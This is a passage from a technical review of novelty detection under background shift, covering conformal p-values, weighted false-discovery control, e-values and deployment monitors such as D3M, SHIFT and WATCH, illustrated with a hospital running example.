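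| uPU | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| PULSE | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| CoLOR | 0.91 | 0.95 |

CLIP's features reduced the domain classifier's disadvantage from 0.37 to 0.08. Even a classifier trained only on the source labelled 97% of the shifted indoor scenes correctly. A likely reason is that good features put novel cases far from all known ones, so a simple model can separate them without confusing them with a known group that has grown. In the running example, this would let a domain classifier learn both the larger difference between A and B and the smaller one between B and the novel group.

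But the backbone may have already seen a class that is new to the detector. CLIP's training data are not public, so researchers can't choose a novel class they know it has never seen. Chaudhari and colleagues consider a fair comparison infeasible for this reason.

The effect can be large. On CIFAR100, they tested ZOC, which uses CLIP and learns from neither the source nor the target data. Its AUPRC averaged 0.74, more than twice the 0.33 of CoLOR with a network trained from scratch. It reached 0.96 when the novel class was streetcars, a common subject of captioned photographs, but only 0.32 for butterflies. Background shift hardly affects ZOC because it doesn't learn from the source. But its AUPRC on SUN397 was only 0.23, so prior knowledge isn't always enough.

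The smaller backbone, ResNet50, may have the same problem. It was trained on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs whose labels include alp, valley, volcano, lakeside and seashore. These overlap with the natural landscapes used as novel groups, although Chaudhari and colleagues chose SUN397 because they regard its categories as completely different from ImageNet's. RoBERTa, the language model used in the review tests, was also trained on a large and varied body of text, which must have mentioned musical instruments and software.

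This makes the absolute scores a poor forecast of performance on a new disease, though it doesn't invalidate the comparison between CoLOR and a domain classifier, because both used the same features. It is reasonable to look for landscapes with a backbone that already represents them well. But no backbone trained before 2020 was trained on scans of COVID-19 patients, and its features may not have separated those scans from scans of other lung infections. CIFAR100 was the only dataset on which CoLOR had no pretrained features, and its AUPRC was lowest there. That dataset also has tiny images and a small training set, so one can't attribute the whole difference to pretraining.

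A better benchmark would pretrain the backbone on public data after removing every example of the novel class. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest building one from a public collection such as LAION, but expect this to take considerable effort.

### Networks of papers and products

Chung and colleagues built RECO-SLIP (Recall-Constrained Optimization with Selective Link Prediction) on CoNoC's constrained training. It uses links between records, such as joint purchases of products, instead of category labels, because members of the same category tend to link to each other.

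RECO-SLIP uses a graph neural network, which computes a record's features from its own measurements and those of the records linked to it. It trains the network as CoNoC does, but adds a link-prediction loss. If $g_i$ is the list of features for record $i$ and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, this loss is

$$-\frac{1}{|E_+|}\sum_{(i,j)\in E_+}\ln\sigma(g_i\cdot g_j)\;-\;\frac{1}{|E_-|}\sum_{(i,j)\in E_-}\ln\bigl(1-\sigma(g_i\cdot g_j)\bigr),$$

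where $E_+$ is a set of linked pairs and $E_-$ a set of unlinked ones. Minimizing it makes the features of linked records similar and those of unlinked records different. If papers on a new topic mostly cite each other, their features move together and away from those of older topics.

Choosing the unlinked pairs is difficult. One test network has 13,752 products and therefore about 95 million pairs, most of them unlinked. RECO-SLIP leaves out pairs of source records, which are all known and don't need to be separated. It also leaves out source-target pairs, because the constrained training already pushes the two datasets apart. That leaves about 36 million pairs of target records. With a minimum flag rate of $m$, the method ignores the fraction $m$ of target records with the highest novelty scores and samples from the rest, where the detector is most likely to have missed novel cases.

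Chung and colleagues tested the method on five networks. In four, they created a severe shift by putting 10% of some known categories and 90% of others into the source. If two such categories were the same size, one would be nine times as common as the other in the source and one-ninth as common in the target. The fifth network, made up of robotics-related papers from 1990 to 2012, had a natural shift. Papers from before 2007 formed the source, and the novel category, systems and control, didn't exist until 2007. By the later years, computer vision and machine learning made up a larger share of the papers, and artificial intelligence a smaller share.

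The table shows the AUROC on each network, with an oracle that learned from the true novelty labels for comparison:

| Network | Novel share | Domain classifier | Constraint only | RECO-SLIP | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (citations) | 12.9% | 0.705 | 0.755 | 0.770 | 0.953 |
| CiteSeer (citations) | 24.6% | 0.717 | 0.714 | 0.745 | 0.864 |
| Computers (purchases) | 3.4% | 0.877 | 0.946 | 0.948 | 0.986 |
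| Photo (purchases) | 7.2% | 0.671 | 0.795 | 0.810 | 0.985 |
| Robotics papers (citations) | 5.1% | 0.628 | 0.703 | 0.710 | 0.847 |

The robotics papers are the most realistic test, because the researchers didn't design the shift. On these papers, RECO-SLIP closed a little over a third of the gap between the domain classifier and the oracle. The link-prediction step raised scores by 0.002 to 0.031 across the five networks, but most of these scores have standard errors of about 0.01 to 0.03, so it is unclear how much the step helps on any one network. Restricting the choice of pairs did at least as well as sampling from all pairs on every network, but the margins were again small.

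On two of the networks, Photo and CiteSeer, none of the trained models flagged less than 1% of the source, so Chung and colleagues raised the false-alarm limit to 5%. A user can notice this problem without labels for the novel group, but a higher limit allows more false alarms in known categories that have grown.

The method assumes that novel records link mainly to each other, and links can make detection worse when they don't. For example, the first papers in a new field may mostly cite older fields. The link-prediction loss would then make their features resemble those of the known papers they cite. Chung and colleagues kept the pattern of links fixed in the four constructed tests and left changes in how categories link to one another for future work.

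## Flagging individual cases with a controlled share of false alarms

The constrained rule limits false alarms on the source data, but a doctor who examines the flagged patients cares about what share of those flags are wrong. In the running example, a source limit of 1% led to 832 flags, and 40% of them were false. Conformal methods let the hospital choose the percentage of false flags in advance, but the hospital has to know how the known population has shifted.

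### Conformal p-values and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

A conformal p-value turns any anomaly score into a measure of evidence. The hospital splits its source data in two, trains a detector on one part, and keeps the other part as calibration cases. If the $n$ calibration cases have scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, with higher meaning more unusual, a new case with score $s$ gets

$$p = \frac{1+\#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}.$$

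With 99 calibration cases, a patient who scores above all but three of them has a p-value of 0.04. If the patient comes from the same population as the calibration cases, all 100 possible ranks are equally likely, so the chance of a p-value of 0.04 or lower is 4%. This holds for any detector. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, point out that a weak detector still gives valid p-values but leads to few discoveries.

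When the hospital tests many patients, some known cases will have low p-values by chance. In the running example, flagging every record with a p-value of 0.05 or less would produce about 475 false alarms among the 9,500 known records, even without background shift. If the detector also caught all 500 novel records, nearly half of the flags would be wrong. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of flags that fall on known cases, with the share set to zero if there are no flags.

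The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps this rate below a chosen target $q$. It sorts the $m$ p-values, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $kq/m$, and flags the $k$ cases with the smallest p-values. A threshold $t$ flags at most about $mt$ known cases, so if it flags $k$ cases in total, the false share is about $mt/k$. The procedure uses the highest threshold that keeps this estimate at or below $q$.

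Suppose the known population is fixed, the novel records score higher than all other records, and $q$ is 10%. The p-value threshold is then about 0.0055, and the procedure flags about 552 records, 52 of them known. The hospital needs about 180 calibration cases to produce p-values that low. With only 99, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, and the procedure flags nothing unless at least 1,000 records have that value.

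### Weights for a shifted population

Background shift makes these p-values too small for groups that have grown. If the most unusual 1% of the source all belongs to B, 3.5% of known target cases get p-values of 0.01 or less. With the false-alarm share set at 10%, the procedure would then flag about 749 records, and a third of the flags would be wrong.

Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, correct this by giving each record the weight $w = dP_K/dP_S$, the density ratio between the known target cases and the source. Adapted to scores where higher means more unusual, the p-value of target case $j$ is

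$$p_j = \frac{w_j+\sum_{i:\,s_i\ge s_j} w_i}{w_j+\sum_{i=1}^n w_i}.$$

The rank argument changes only slightly. If someone shuffled a known target case in with the calibration cases, each record's chance of being the target case would be proportional to its weight.

This assumes support overlap and known weights. Overlap is needed because no weight can make up for a kind of known case that the source never contained. As an example of known weights, Jin and Candès describe a company that deliberately added women to its reference set of normal transactions and therefore knows how it altered the mix. A hospital in a pandemic has no record of how its mix of patients changed.

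In the running example, the weights equal the earlier resampling factors, 0.375 for A and 3.5 for B. With 79 A and 20 B calibration cases, the weights add up to 99.625. The smallest possible p-values are then:

| New case | Weight | Smallest weighted p-value | Smallest unweighted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted like A | 0.375 | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| Weighted like B | 3.5 | 0.034 | 0.01 |

The true weight of a novel case outside the source's support is undefined, because neither known population produces such cases. A model of the weights extrapolates in practice, and it may give a novel patient the weight of a B patient if B is the most similar group. Even the most extreme score then gives a p-value of 0.034, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would flag the patient only if it flagged almost 3,400 cases in total. Lowering the p-value to 0.0055 would take about 630 calibration cases instead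 of 180.

### When the novel group contaminates the weights

A hospital that doesn't know the weights might train a domain classifier on the calibration cases and the target data. But this estimates $dP_T/dP_S$, where the target distribution $P_T$ includes the novel group. Under separability, this hardly matters for known cases, because their estimated weights are all scaled down by the same factor, $1-\alpha$, which cancels in the p-value. A novel case gets an enormous estimated weight, because the source contains nothing like it. That weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the p-value tends to 1.

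With the 99 calibration cases, the most extreme possible score gives these p-values:

| Estimated weight of the novel case | P-value |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 |

The hospital becomes less likely to find the novel group as the classifier gets better at separating it. The output does not reveal this failure, because false alarms stay under control and the absence of flags looks like evidence that no new group has arrived.

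Clipping the weights can help. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation*, estimate weights with a classifier of this kind and clip them at the 95th percentile. If both samples in the running example have 10,000 records, the novel group makes up 2.5% of the pool, so clipping at the 95th percentile of the pooled weights would lower its weight to B's. The p-value could then fall to 0.034 again. If the novel group made up more than 10% of the target, it would exceed 5% of the pool and clipping would leave its weight unchanged.

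A safer approach is to estimate the weights from data without novel cases, such as records from a second hospital whose known population has shifted in the same way. Another option is to base the weights on a few background facts, such as age. If the whole novel group falls in an age band that holds 20% of the known target cases, that band's estimated weight is only about 26% too high relative to the other bands, because the source also contains patients of that age. Weighting by age works only if known patients of the same age look as they did before.

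Group labels can make weights unnecessary. If the distribution of cases within each known group hasn't changed, the hospital can compute one p-value against the A calibration cases and another against the B cases, then use the larger. For a known patient, the p-value against their own group is valid whatever that group's share, so the larger one is too. The smallest possible p-value is again higher, about 0.048 with 20 B cases. *MMDCP* (2025) develops conformal methods for this kind of problem, with several labelled classes under label shift and some outliers.

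### Why weights break the usual guarantee

All the p-values use the same calibration cases, so they aren't independent. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, proved that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the FDR when the p-values are unweighted. The p-values all tend to be too small if the calibration cases happen to have low scores, and too large if the scores are high. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) formally defines this kind of dependence as the condition that, for any known case, a larger p-value never makes it less likely that the p-values as a whole are high. Benjamini–Hochberg controls the FDR whenever this condition holds.

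With weights, the same change in the calibration sample can raise one p-value and lower another. Suppose every B case looks more unusual than every A case, and two new patients are weighted like B. The first scores above all the calibration cases, and the second scores between the two groups. If the calibration sample contains 15 B cases instead of 20, the first patient's p-value rises from 0.034 to 0.040 because the total weight is smaller. The second patient's p-value falls from 0.71 to 0.64 because fewer heavily weighted cases score above that patient. Jin and Candès prove that the property can fail, and find that this is likely when the heavily weighted cases are also the ones that look most unusual.

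Their remedy, weighted conformalized selection, gives each target case its own threshold:

1. For target case $j$, recompute every other target case's p-value as if $j$ belonged to the calibration sample.
2. Set $j$'s own p-value to zero, run the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, and count the flags. Call this number $R_j$.
3. Flag $j$ provisionally if its real p-value is at most $qR_j/m$.
4. Give each provisional flag a random number $\xi_j$ between 0 and 1. Keep the cases with $\xi_jR_j \le r$, for the largest $r$ at which at least $r$ cases qualify.

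Suppose $j$ is a known case, and consider the calibration cases and $j$ as an unordered set. The recomputed p-values depend only on that set and the other target cases, so they contain no information about which member of the set is $j$. The threshold is therefore independent of $j$'s p-value, and the chance that $j$ passes it is at most $qR_j/m$. The last step limits what a false flag adds to the false share to at most $1/R_j$ on average. Each known case then contributes at most $q/m$ to the FDR, so the FDR is at most $q$ times the known share of the target. With $q = 10\%$, the limit in the running example is 9.5%.

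This guarantee requires exact weights. For the related task of selecting cases whose unseen outcome exceeds a threshold, Jin and Candès also bound the effect of errors in the weights. If the weights are estimated from separate data and are never wrong by more than a factor of $\gamma$, the FDR is at most about $\gamma^2q$ in a large batch. When $q$ is 10%, a factor of 1.25 raises the limit to 15.6%, and a factor of 2 raises it to 40%. Because $\gamma$ must cover the largest error, one badly estimated region can make the bound useless.

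Jin and Candès tested the outlier version on simulated data with 1,000 calibration cases, 1,000 target cases and known weights. The FDR stayed below the limit for novel shares from 10% to 50%. The plain Benjamini–Hochberg procedure also stayed below its target and found almost the same number of novel cases. In a test on bank marketing calls, with successful calls as the outliers, the two methods disagreed on at most five of about 3,700 records. The choice of score affected detection much more than the choice of method. A classifier trained on earlier successful calls found far more of them than a detector trained only on unsuccessful ones, but a hospital could not train such a classifier for a new disease because it would have no earlier examples.

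### How far the simpler procedure can overshoot

These experiments left open whether the plain procedure always controls the FDR with weighted p-values. Lim (2026) proved in *Almost Controlled* that it doesn't. In one counterexample, with 80 calibration cases and eight test cases, the FDR is 11.4% against a target of 10%. This counterexample comes from the selection task and uses extreme weights, the largest 137 times the smallest. Another has no novel cases, and its FDR is only slightly above the target, at 80.02% against 80%.

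The larger excess arises when several test cases that should be flagged have the same p-value, close to a Benjamini–Hochberg threshold. They then all pass or all fail, depending on the calibration sample. If they pass, the threshold for the other cases rises. In Lim's constructions, this tends to happen when the known cases' p-values are too low, so the higher threshold produces more false alarms.

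Let $B$ be the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. Lim proves that the relative excess over the target is at most of order $\sqrt{Bm/(nq)}$ when that quantity is small. He also searched for bad cases numerically. When $B$ was at most a tenth of $n$, none of the 909 configurations he optimized had a relative excess above

$$0.17\sqrt{\frac{Bm}{nq}}.$$

With more extreme weights, the worst FDR he found was 1.52 times the target.

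In the running example, $B$ is about 9.3. With 10,000 calibration cases, batches of 100 patients and a target of 10%, the rule of thumb gives an FDR of up to about 11.6%. Proving that the FDR stays below 13% for the same batches would require about 355,000 calibration cases. A hospital that needs a strict guarantee can use weighted conformalized selection or run the plain procedure at a lower target, which Lim shows how to calculate. For most other hospitals, errors in the weights are likely to matter more than this excess over the target.

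### Small calibration samples

Weighting also reduces the amount of useful calibration data. Hennhöfer and Preisach measure this with the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which is about 39 for the 99 calibration cases in the running example. One standard way to get smaller p-values is to multiply the new case's own weight in the numerator by a random number between 0 and 1. A patient weighted like B with the highest score then gets a p-value drawn evenly between 0 and 0.034. Two identical patients may get different results, and one with a new disease may go unflagged through bad luck.

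Hennhöfer and Preisach instead fit a smooth curve to the weighted calibration scores and use the area beyond the new score as the p-value. This removes the minimum and the random number, but also the finite-sample guarantee, because the curve has to extrapolate beyond the highest calibration score. They compared the methods on nine datasets with about 5% anomalies and an FDR target of 10%. The table gives the share of anomalies found on five of them:

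| Dataset | Calibration cases | Weighted | Weighted, with random numbers | Weighted, smoothed | Unweighted, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WBC | 106 | 0% | 10% | 42% | 50% |
| Breast Cancer | 222 | 0% | 4% | 27% | 35% |
| Vowels | 703 | 0% | 1% | 12% | 12% |
| Musk | about 1,500 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mammography | about 5,500 | 4% | 4% | 8% | 9% |

The standard weighted p-values yielded no discoveries on five of the nine datasets. Smoothing helped most with small samples, and its FDR was above 10% on only one dataset, where it was 11.2% with weights.

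The weighted methods never found more anomalies than their unweighted counterparts. Hennhöfer and Preisach attribute the loss to the smaller effective sample. But they split each dataset at random, so the anomalies were the main systematic difference between the calibration and test data. This left little background shift to correct, and contaminated weights would also have reduced detection. The experiment shows how much weighting reduces detection when it isn't needed, but not how much it helps when the known population has changed.

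Pooling evidence from several patients can also give a p-value below the minimum for one patient. In *ConfHIT*, Laghuvarapu, Jin and Sun (2026) designed a weighted test for whether a batch of candidate drugs contains at least one that works, and they note that it can also test for at least one outlier. The test compares the batch with others formed by shuffling its members among the calibration cases. If two patients weighted like B both outscore the 99 calibration cases, the full version of the test gives a p-value of about 0.002, compared with 0.034 for each patient alone. The hospital would learn only that at least one of the two is novel, and it would have to choose the pair before seeing the scores.

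### Using all the source data

Splitting the source leaves fewer records for both training and calibration. Lee, Popov and Ren (2026), in *Full conformal novelty detection*, use every source record for both. In the simplest version, they train a detector on the source and target data together, without marking which dataset each record came from. Training then treats a known target case the same way as a source record, so their scores remain comparable.

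They replace p-values with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 for a known case and should be large for a novel one. With weights and a data-driven threshold $T_j$, it is

$$e_j = \frac{w_j+\sum_i w_i}{w_j+\sum_{i:\,s_i\ge T_j}w_i} \quad\text{if } s_j \ge T_j, \qquad e_j = 0 \quad\text{otherwise}.$$

The procedure flags the cases with the $k$ largest e-values, for the largest $k$ at which they are all at least $m/(qk)$. If it flags $R$ cases, each known case among them adds $1/R$ to the false share, and $1/R$ is at most $qe_j/m$. Since $e_j$ averages at most 1 for a known case, each known case adds at most $q/m$ on average. This argument only adds up averages, so it holds however the e-values depend on each other. It also holds with weights, as long as they are correct.

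The approach also allows choosing a different detector for each target case. Doing the same with p-values can push the FDR above its target. In an example with three source cases, two target cases and nothing novel, choosing between two scores for each target case and then running the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure gives an FDR of 60% against a target of 50%.

In simulations with a known shift, 150 source cases and a target of 10%, the full-data method found substantially more novel cases than e-value methods that split the source. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with weighted p-values sometimes found even more, but without a guarantee. Lee, Popov and Ren ran an unweighted test with 2,000 harmless chatbot prompts as the source, looking for 20 malicious prompts among 100 new ones. Their method generally did better than the best split-sample detector.

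E-values don't remove the limit set by the calibration sample. In the running example, a case weighted like B can have an e-value of at most about 29.5, the inverse of 0.034. In a target of 10,000, the procedure could still flag that case only if it flagged almost 3,400 in total.

### A limit on false alarms does not promise detection

A procedure that flags nothing has an FDR of zero, so the guarantee holds even when the detector is useless, the calibration sample is too small, or the weights push every novel case's p-value towards 1. The bound for the constrained rule covers missed cases as well as false alarms and needs no weights, but it also guarantees little when the novel group is small.

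The FDR guarantee is most informative when there may be no novel group. If there is none, every flag is false, so the FDR equals the chance of raising any flag. With exact weights and a target of 10%, a hospital has at most a 10% chance of announcing a new group in a batch that contains none. The constrained rule doesn't offer this protection, because it raises false alarms up to its allowed rate whether or not anything is novel.

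Both the FDR and this 10% are averages over possible calibration samples. Hennhöfer and colleagues explain that a hospital that uses the same sample for years may have drawn an unlucky one. If the background has not shifted, the hospital can enlarge the p-values so that they are valid for its particular sample with, say, 90% confidence, but it will then find fewer novel cases.

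## Alarms for the whole data stream

Some monitors raise a single alarm for a batch or stream of records instead of identifying the novel cases. They test whether the inputs have changed or whether the model has become less accurate. Such an alarm can come early, but a new group is only one possible cause, and some new groups don't trigger any alarm.

### Two-sample tests

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Koch, Schürch and colleagues (2022) tested a case-by-case detector called ODIN on handwritten digits. ODIN scores each image by a classifier's confidence, and they set its threshold to flag 5% of familiar images. When the training data contained no 5s, ODIN flagged 80% of the 5s it was later given. When the training data contained all ten digits and the new data consisted entirely of 5s, it flagged only 4%, because no single image was unusual.

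Tests that compare whole datasets, called two-sample tests, can detect such a change. In their 2023 study, Koch and colleagues compared three of them:

- The classifier test trains a domain classifier on part of each dataset, then compares its average output on the remaining records. Shuffling those records between the datasets many times shows how large a gap chance alone would produce.
- The kernel test trains a network to measure how similar two images are. It checks whether images resemble others from their own dataset more than those from the other dataset.
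- The output test compares the monitored model's predicted probabilities on the two datasets, one class at a time.

The classifier test worked best. On tissue images from five hospitals, it very reliably detected a target that came from only one of them. The researchers also used 130,576 retinal photographs, with targets made up entirely of one subgroup. The table shows how often the classifier test detected the change, with a 5% false-alarm rate:

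| Images in the target | 10 images from each dataset | 30 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of three quality grades | 16% | 73% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Patients with other conditions, such as cataract | 68% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Women | 7% | 28% | 58% | 78% | 100% |
| One ethnic group (average over groups) | 79% | 91% | 93% | 99% | 100% |

With 100 images from each dataset, not counting those used for training, the kernel test detected the change in quality 22% of the time and the output test 24%. When the researchers cut the training data to 1%, the classifier test's detection rate for that change fell from 100% to 72%.

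Such changes can lower accuracy. A tumour detector in the same study was right on 93% of images from one hospital and 76% from another. But Koch and colleagues note that a detected shift doesn't necessarily mean worse performance.

An alarm also doesn't mean that a new group has arrived. If the running example had no novel records, a sample of 30 would include about 6 records from B in the source and about 21 in the target, so a test that could tell A from B would fire almost every time. If instead A and B had kept their old proportions and only the novel group had arrived, 30 target records would include one or two novel ones, and the test would usually miss them.

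### D3M and disagreement among models

A hospital may care more about whether its model still works than about whether its data have changed. Measuring accuracy takes outcomes, which may arrive late or never. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement among models as a substitute. Their method, D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring), has three steps:

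1. Train a network whose last layer gives a probability distribution over each class's score instead of a single number. The average prediction serves as the deployed model, and random draws from the distribution give alternative predictions.
2. Draw a batch of $m$ held-out source records and make 5,000 sets of alternative predictions for it. Find the set that disagrees most with the deployed model, and record its disagreement rate. Repeat this for 1,000 batches.
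3. Calculate the same number for each batch of new records. Raise an alarm if it exceeds, say, 90% of the values from the source batches.

If $\bar y_i$ is the deployed model's prediction for record $i$ and $\hat y_i^{(k)}$ is the prediction in set $k$, the number is

$$\phi = \max_k \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbf{1}\{\hat y_i^{(k)} \ne \bar y_i\}.$$

The third step doesn't use the training data, which helps if privacy rules prevent the hospital from keeping them.

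The guarantees apply to an idealized two-class version, which searches all models in a family that have source error no higher than the deployed model's, $\varepsilon_f$. Nguyen and colleagues call a shift harmless if none of these models disagrees with the deployed one more often on the target than on the source. For harmless shifts, the false-alarm rate exceeds the chosen level by at most a term that shrinks exponentially as the training sample grows.

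For harmful shifts, let $\xi$ be the largest increase in any model's disagreement rate, and $V$ the VC dimension of the set of models searched. When $\xi$ is above $2\varepsilon_f$, the ideal version detects the shift with probability close to $1-\beta$, given enough training data and a batch of order

$$m \sim \frac{V+\ln(1/\beta)}{(\xi-2\varepsilon_f)^2}.$$

But the method compares only the highest disagreement rate on each dataset. One model's rate can rise from source to target while the rate of another model, which was higher on the source, falls. If the highest rate on the target is no higher than on the source, the detection rate stays near the false-alarm level, and more data don't help.

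These definitions concern disagreement rather than lost accuracy, so an alarm means only that accuracy may have fallen. If the correct labelling rule hasn't changed and belongs to the family, a fall in accuracy implies more disagreement, because the correct rule is one of the models searched. Nguyen and colleagues also give a condition under which more disagreement would imply a fall in accuracy, but no shift can meet it. It requires disagreement to rise by at least twice the largest change in the probability of any event, plus another term. Disagreement is itself an event, so its probability can't rise by more than that largest change.

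In the running example, suppose the model that disagrees most does so on 2% of A and 6% of B. Its disagreement rate is then 2.8% on the source and 4.8% on the known target cases, so a large enough batch would trigger an alarm even if it contained no novel records.

Suppose the model disagrees on 6% of A and 2% of B. The source rate is 5.2%, while the A and B records in the target contribute only 3.0 percentage points to the target's rate. The target's total rate exceeds 5.2% only if the model also disagrees on more than 43% of the novel group. Otherwise there is no alarm, because the background shift masks the novel group's effect on the rate.

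A new group can also go undetected when the alternative models make the same mistake as the deployed model. D3M's alternatives all use the same features and differ only in the last layer. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the predictions too alike, so they soften the predicted probabilities and draw labels from them at random. $\phi$ therefore partly measures low confidence. If the network confidently mistakes a new lung infection for a known one, $\phi$ may not rise.

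The hospital tests used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. The model predicted death within 14 days. In one test, Nguyen and colleagues trained it on patients aged 18 to 52 and then mixed in patients over 85, whose death rate was about 8%, compared with 1% for the younger patients. Accuracy fell, and D3M and all the methods it was compared with detected the shift.

In another test, the researchers trained the model on records from before 2018 and monitored it on later half-year periods, up to the end of 2021. Accuracy hardly fell and D3M raised few alarms, which they count as a success. But COVID-19 arrived during those years. If the hospitals admitted COVID-19 patients, D3M raised few alarms even though a new group had appeared. That would be the right result for a monitor of accuracy, but it wouldn't help a hospital find the disease.

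On three public benchmarks, D3M detected harmful shifts in at least 99% of batches of 200 records. Smaller batches gave mixed results. With 50 heart patients, it detected the shift 69% of the time, compared with 98% for a domain-classifier test. These figures are probably optimistic because the researchers chose D3M's settings partly by how often they detected harmful shifts, and a hospital has no examples of the next harmful shift to tune on.

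### Finding where accuracy fell

If outcomes are available, a monitor can look for the patients on whom the model got worse. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues, 2024) presents DriftInspector, which describes subgroups by combinations of known attributes, such as women under 36 who work in the private sector. It lists every combination that covers at least a set share of the training data (1% in the tests). It then compares each subgroup's accuracy in a recent window with its accuracy in a reference window, and ranks the changes by statistical significance.

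On census data, this meant monitoring 192,099 overlapping subgroups. The researchers flipped labels within one subgroup in half of the runs and left the other runs unchanged. DriftInspector classified 92% of runs correctly, compared with 86.5% for the best method that monitored only overall accuracy. The advantage came from small subgroups, whose errors hardly affect overall accuracy.

In the running example, suppose all 500 novel patients have a fever, and feverish patients make up 10% of the target. If the model is right about 90% of known patients and 40% of novel ones, its accuracy falls from 90% to only 87.5% overall, but to 65% among feverish patients. DriftInspector would direct doctors to the feverish patients, but it wouldn't show that half of them have a new disease.

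The method can only monitor familiar subgroups because it needs a baseline accuracy for each. Giobergia and colleagues say it would be pointless to monitor men between 100 and 120 inches tall, for example, since the training data may not contain any. A novel subgroup lacks a baseline for the same reason. Describing subgroups by known attributes makes the results easy to act on, but such descriptions may not fit a disease whose distinguishing feature nobody records.

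SHIFT, a method from Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, tests whether any sufficiently large subgroup has suffered an unacceptable loss of accuracy. It needs outcomes from both source and target. For a subgroup $G$, let $Z_S(x)$ and $Z_T(x)$ be the model's expected loss on patients with measurements $x$ in each population. SHIFT splits the change in loss into two parts:

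$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_T[Z_T-Z_S \mid G]}_{\text{outcomes changed}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_T[Z_S \mid G]-\mathbb{E}_S[Z_S \mid G]}_{\text{mix of patients changed}}.$$

SHIFT uses part of the data to find a suspicious subgroup and the rest to test it, so that the search doesn't bias the test. If the test finds a problem, it checks whether a change in a few variables could explain the problem.

Singh and colleagues applied SHIFT to a model that predicted unplanned readmissions. They had trained the model at an academic hospital and moved it to a safety-net hospital, where its average accuracy was 6.1% lower. SHIFT found that a change in patient mix had reduced accuracy by 15.4% in a subgroup containing 42% of the new patients. It traced this change to the number of emergency visits, which the two hospitals had extracted from their records differently. After the researchers corrected the discrepancy,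 the change in patient mix no longer significantly reduced accuracy in any subgroup. A novelty detector might have mistaken such a data discrepancy for a new kind of patient.

SHIFT is limited to subgroups above a minimum size in both populations. This excludes a novel group that looks unlike any source patient, because $Z_S$ has no meaning where the source has no patients. But SHIFT could detect a new disease that looks like an old one, because outcomes would change among patients who resemble source patients. Detectors without labels can't separate the two diseases.

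### False alarms add up

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate is reasonable if a hospital runs it once. If the hospital runs it every week on fresh data and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is $1-0.95^{52}$, or 93%. Sequential methods limit false alarms over the whole monitoring period.

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations until they become too large to be chance. Suppose a model gives patient $i$ a risk $p_i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the predicted event happens and 0 if not. In its simplest form, the chart plots

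$$C(t)=\max_{s\le t}\left|\sum_{i=s}^{t}(y_i-p_i)\right|.$$

We take the maximum over $s$ because we don't know when a change began. Suppose the model predicts a 10% risk for every patient. This is right on average for most patients, but 5% belong to a novel group in which the event happens to 60%. Each patient then adds an average of 0.025 to the sum, which comes to 25 after 1,000 patients. Chance alone would typically move the sum by about 9.5 over the same number of patients.

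In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) develop a CUSUM chart with moving alarm limits. They simulate the chart without a change and set the limits so that the total chance of a false alarm rises on a schedule to a chosen value, such as 5%.

Feng and colleagues' main concern is that doctors act on predictions. If a model predicts nausea after surgery and the doctor gives a preventive drug, the patient may feel fine, which makes the prediction look wrong. They therefore monitor only patients who received standard care. This works if treatment depends only on factors that the monitor takes into account, or if the bias from other factors stays constant. A new disease could violate both conditions, because doctors may start treating patients differently when they suspect it.

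When researchers applied the chart to records of postoperative nausea and vomiting, it raised an alarm about a fixed model during the COVID-19 pandemic. A model that they kept retraining continued to give accurate risk estimates. The alarm doesn't show that infected patients caused the problem, since the pandemic also changed which operations hospitals performed.

### Betting against an unchanged population

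A martingale monitor needs no fixed end date. It starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each new p-value. If nothing has changed, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no strategy can expect a profit. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use bets that multiply the money by

$$b(p)=1+\epsilon\left(p-\tfrac12\right).$$

With $\epsilon=-1$, a p-value of 0 multiplies the money by 1.5 and a p-value of 1 halves it. If $M_t$ is the money after $t$ records, then without a change,

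$$P(M_t \ge c \text{ for some } t)\le \frac1c.$$

An alarm at 100 units therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever being false, however long the monitor runs.

The form of the bet matters a lot when the novel group is small. Suppose 5% of records are novel and have p-values near zero, and the rest haven't changed. Even with the best fixed $\epsilon$, this bet takes about 1,300 records to reach 100 units. A bet that multiplies the money by 5.95 when the p-value is 0.01 or less, and by 0.95 otherwise, takes about 80 records.

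WATCH runs two martingales. One uses only the inputs, and the other measures how far each outcome is from the model's prediction. When the input monitor detects a change, WATCH starts weighting the p-values of the outcome monitor to allow for the new mix of patients. A new disease could produce any of the three alarm patterns, but so could other changes:

| Input monitor | Outcome monitor | WATCH's diagnosis | New disease that could cause it | Other possible cause |
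|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Quiet | Mild change in the mix of patients | Looks different, but the model predicts its outcomes well | More young adults |
| Alarm | Alarm | Extreme change in the mix | Looks different, and the model predicts its outcomes badly | Patients much older than those in the training data |
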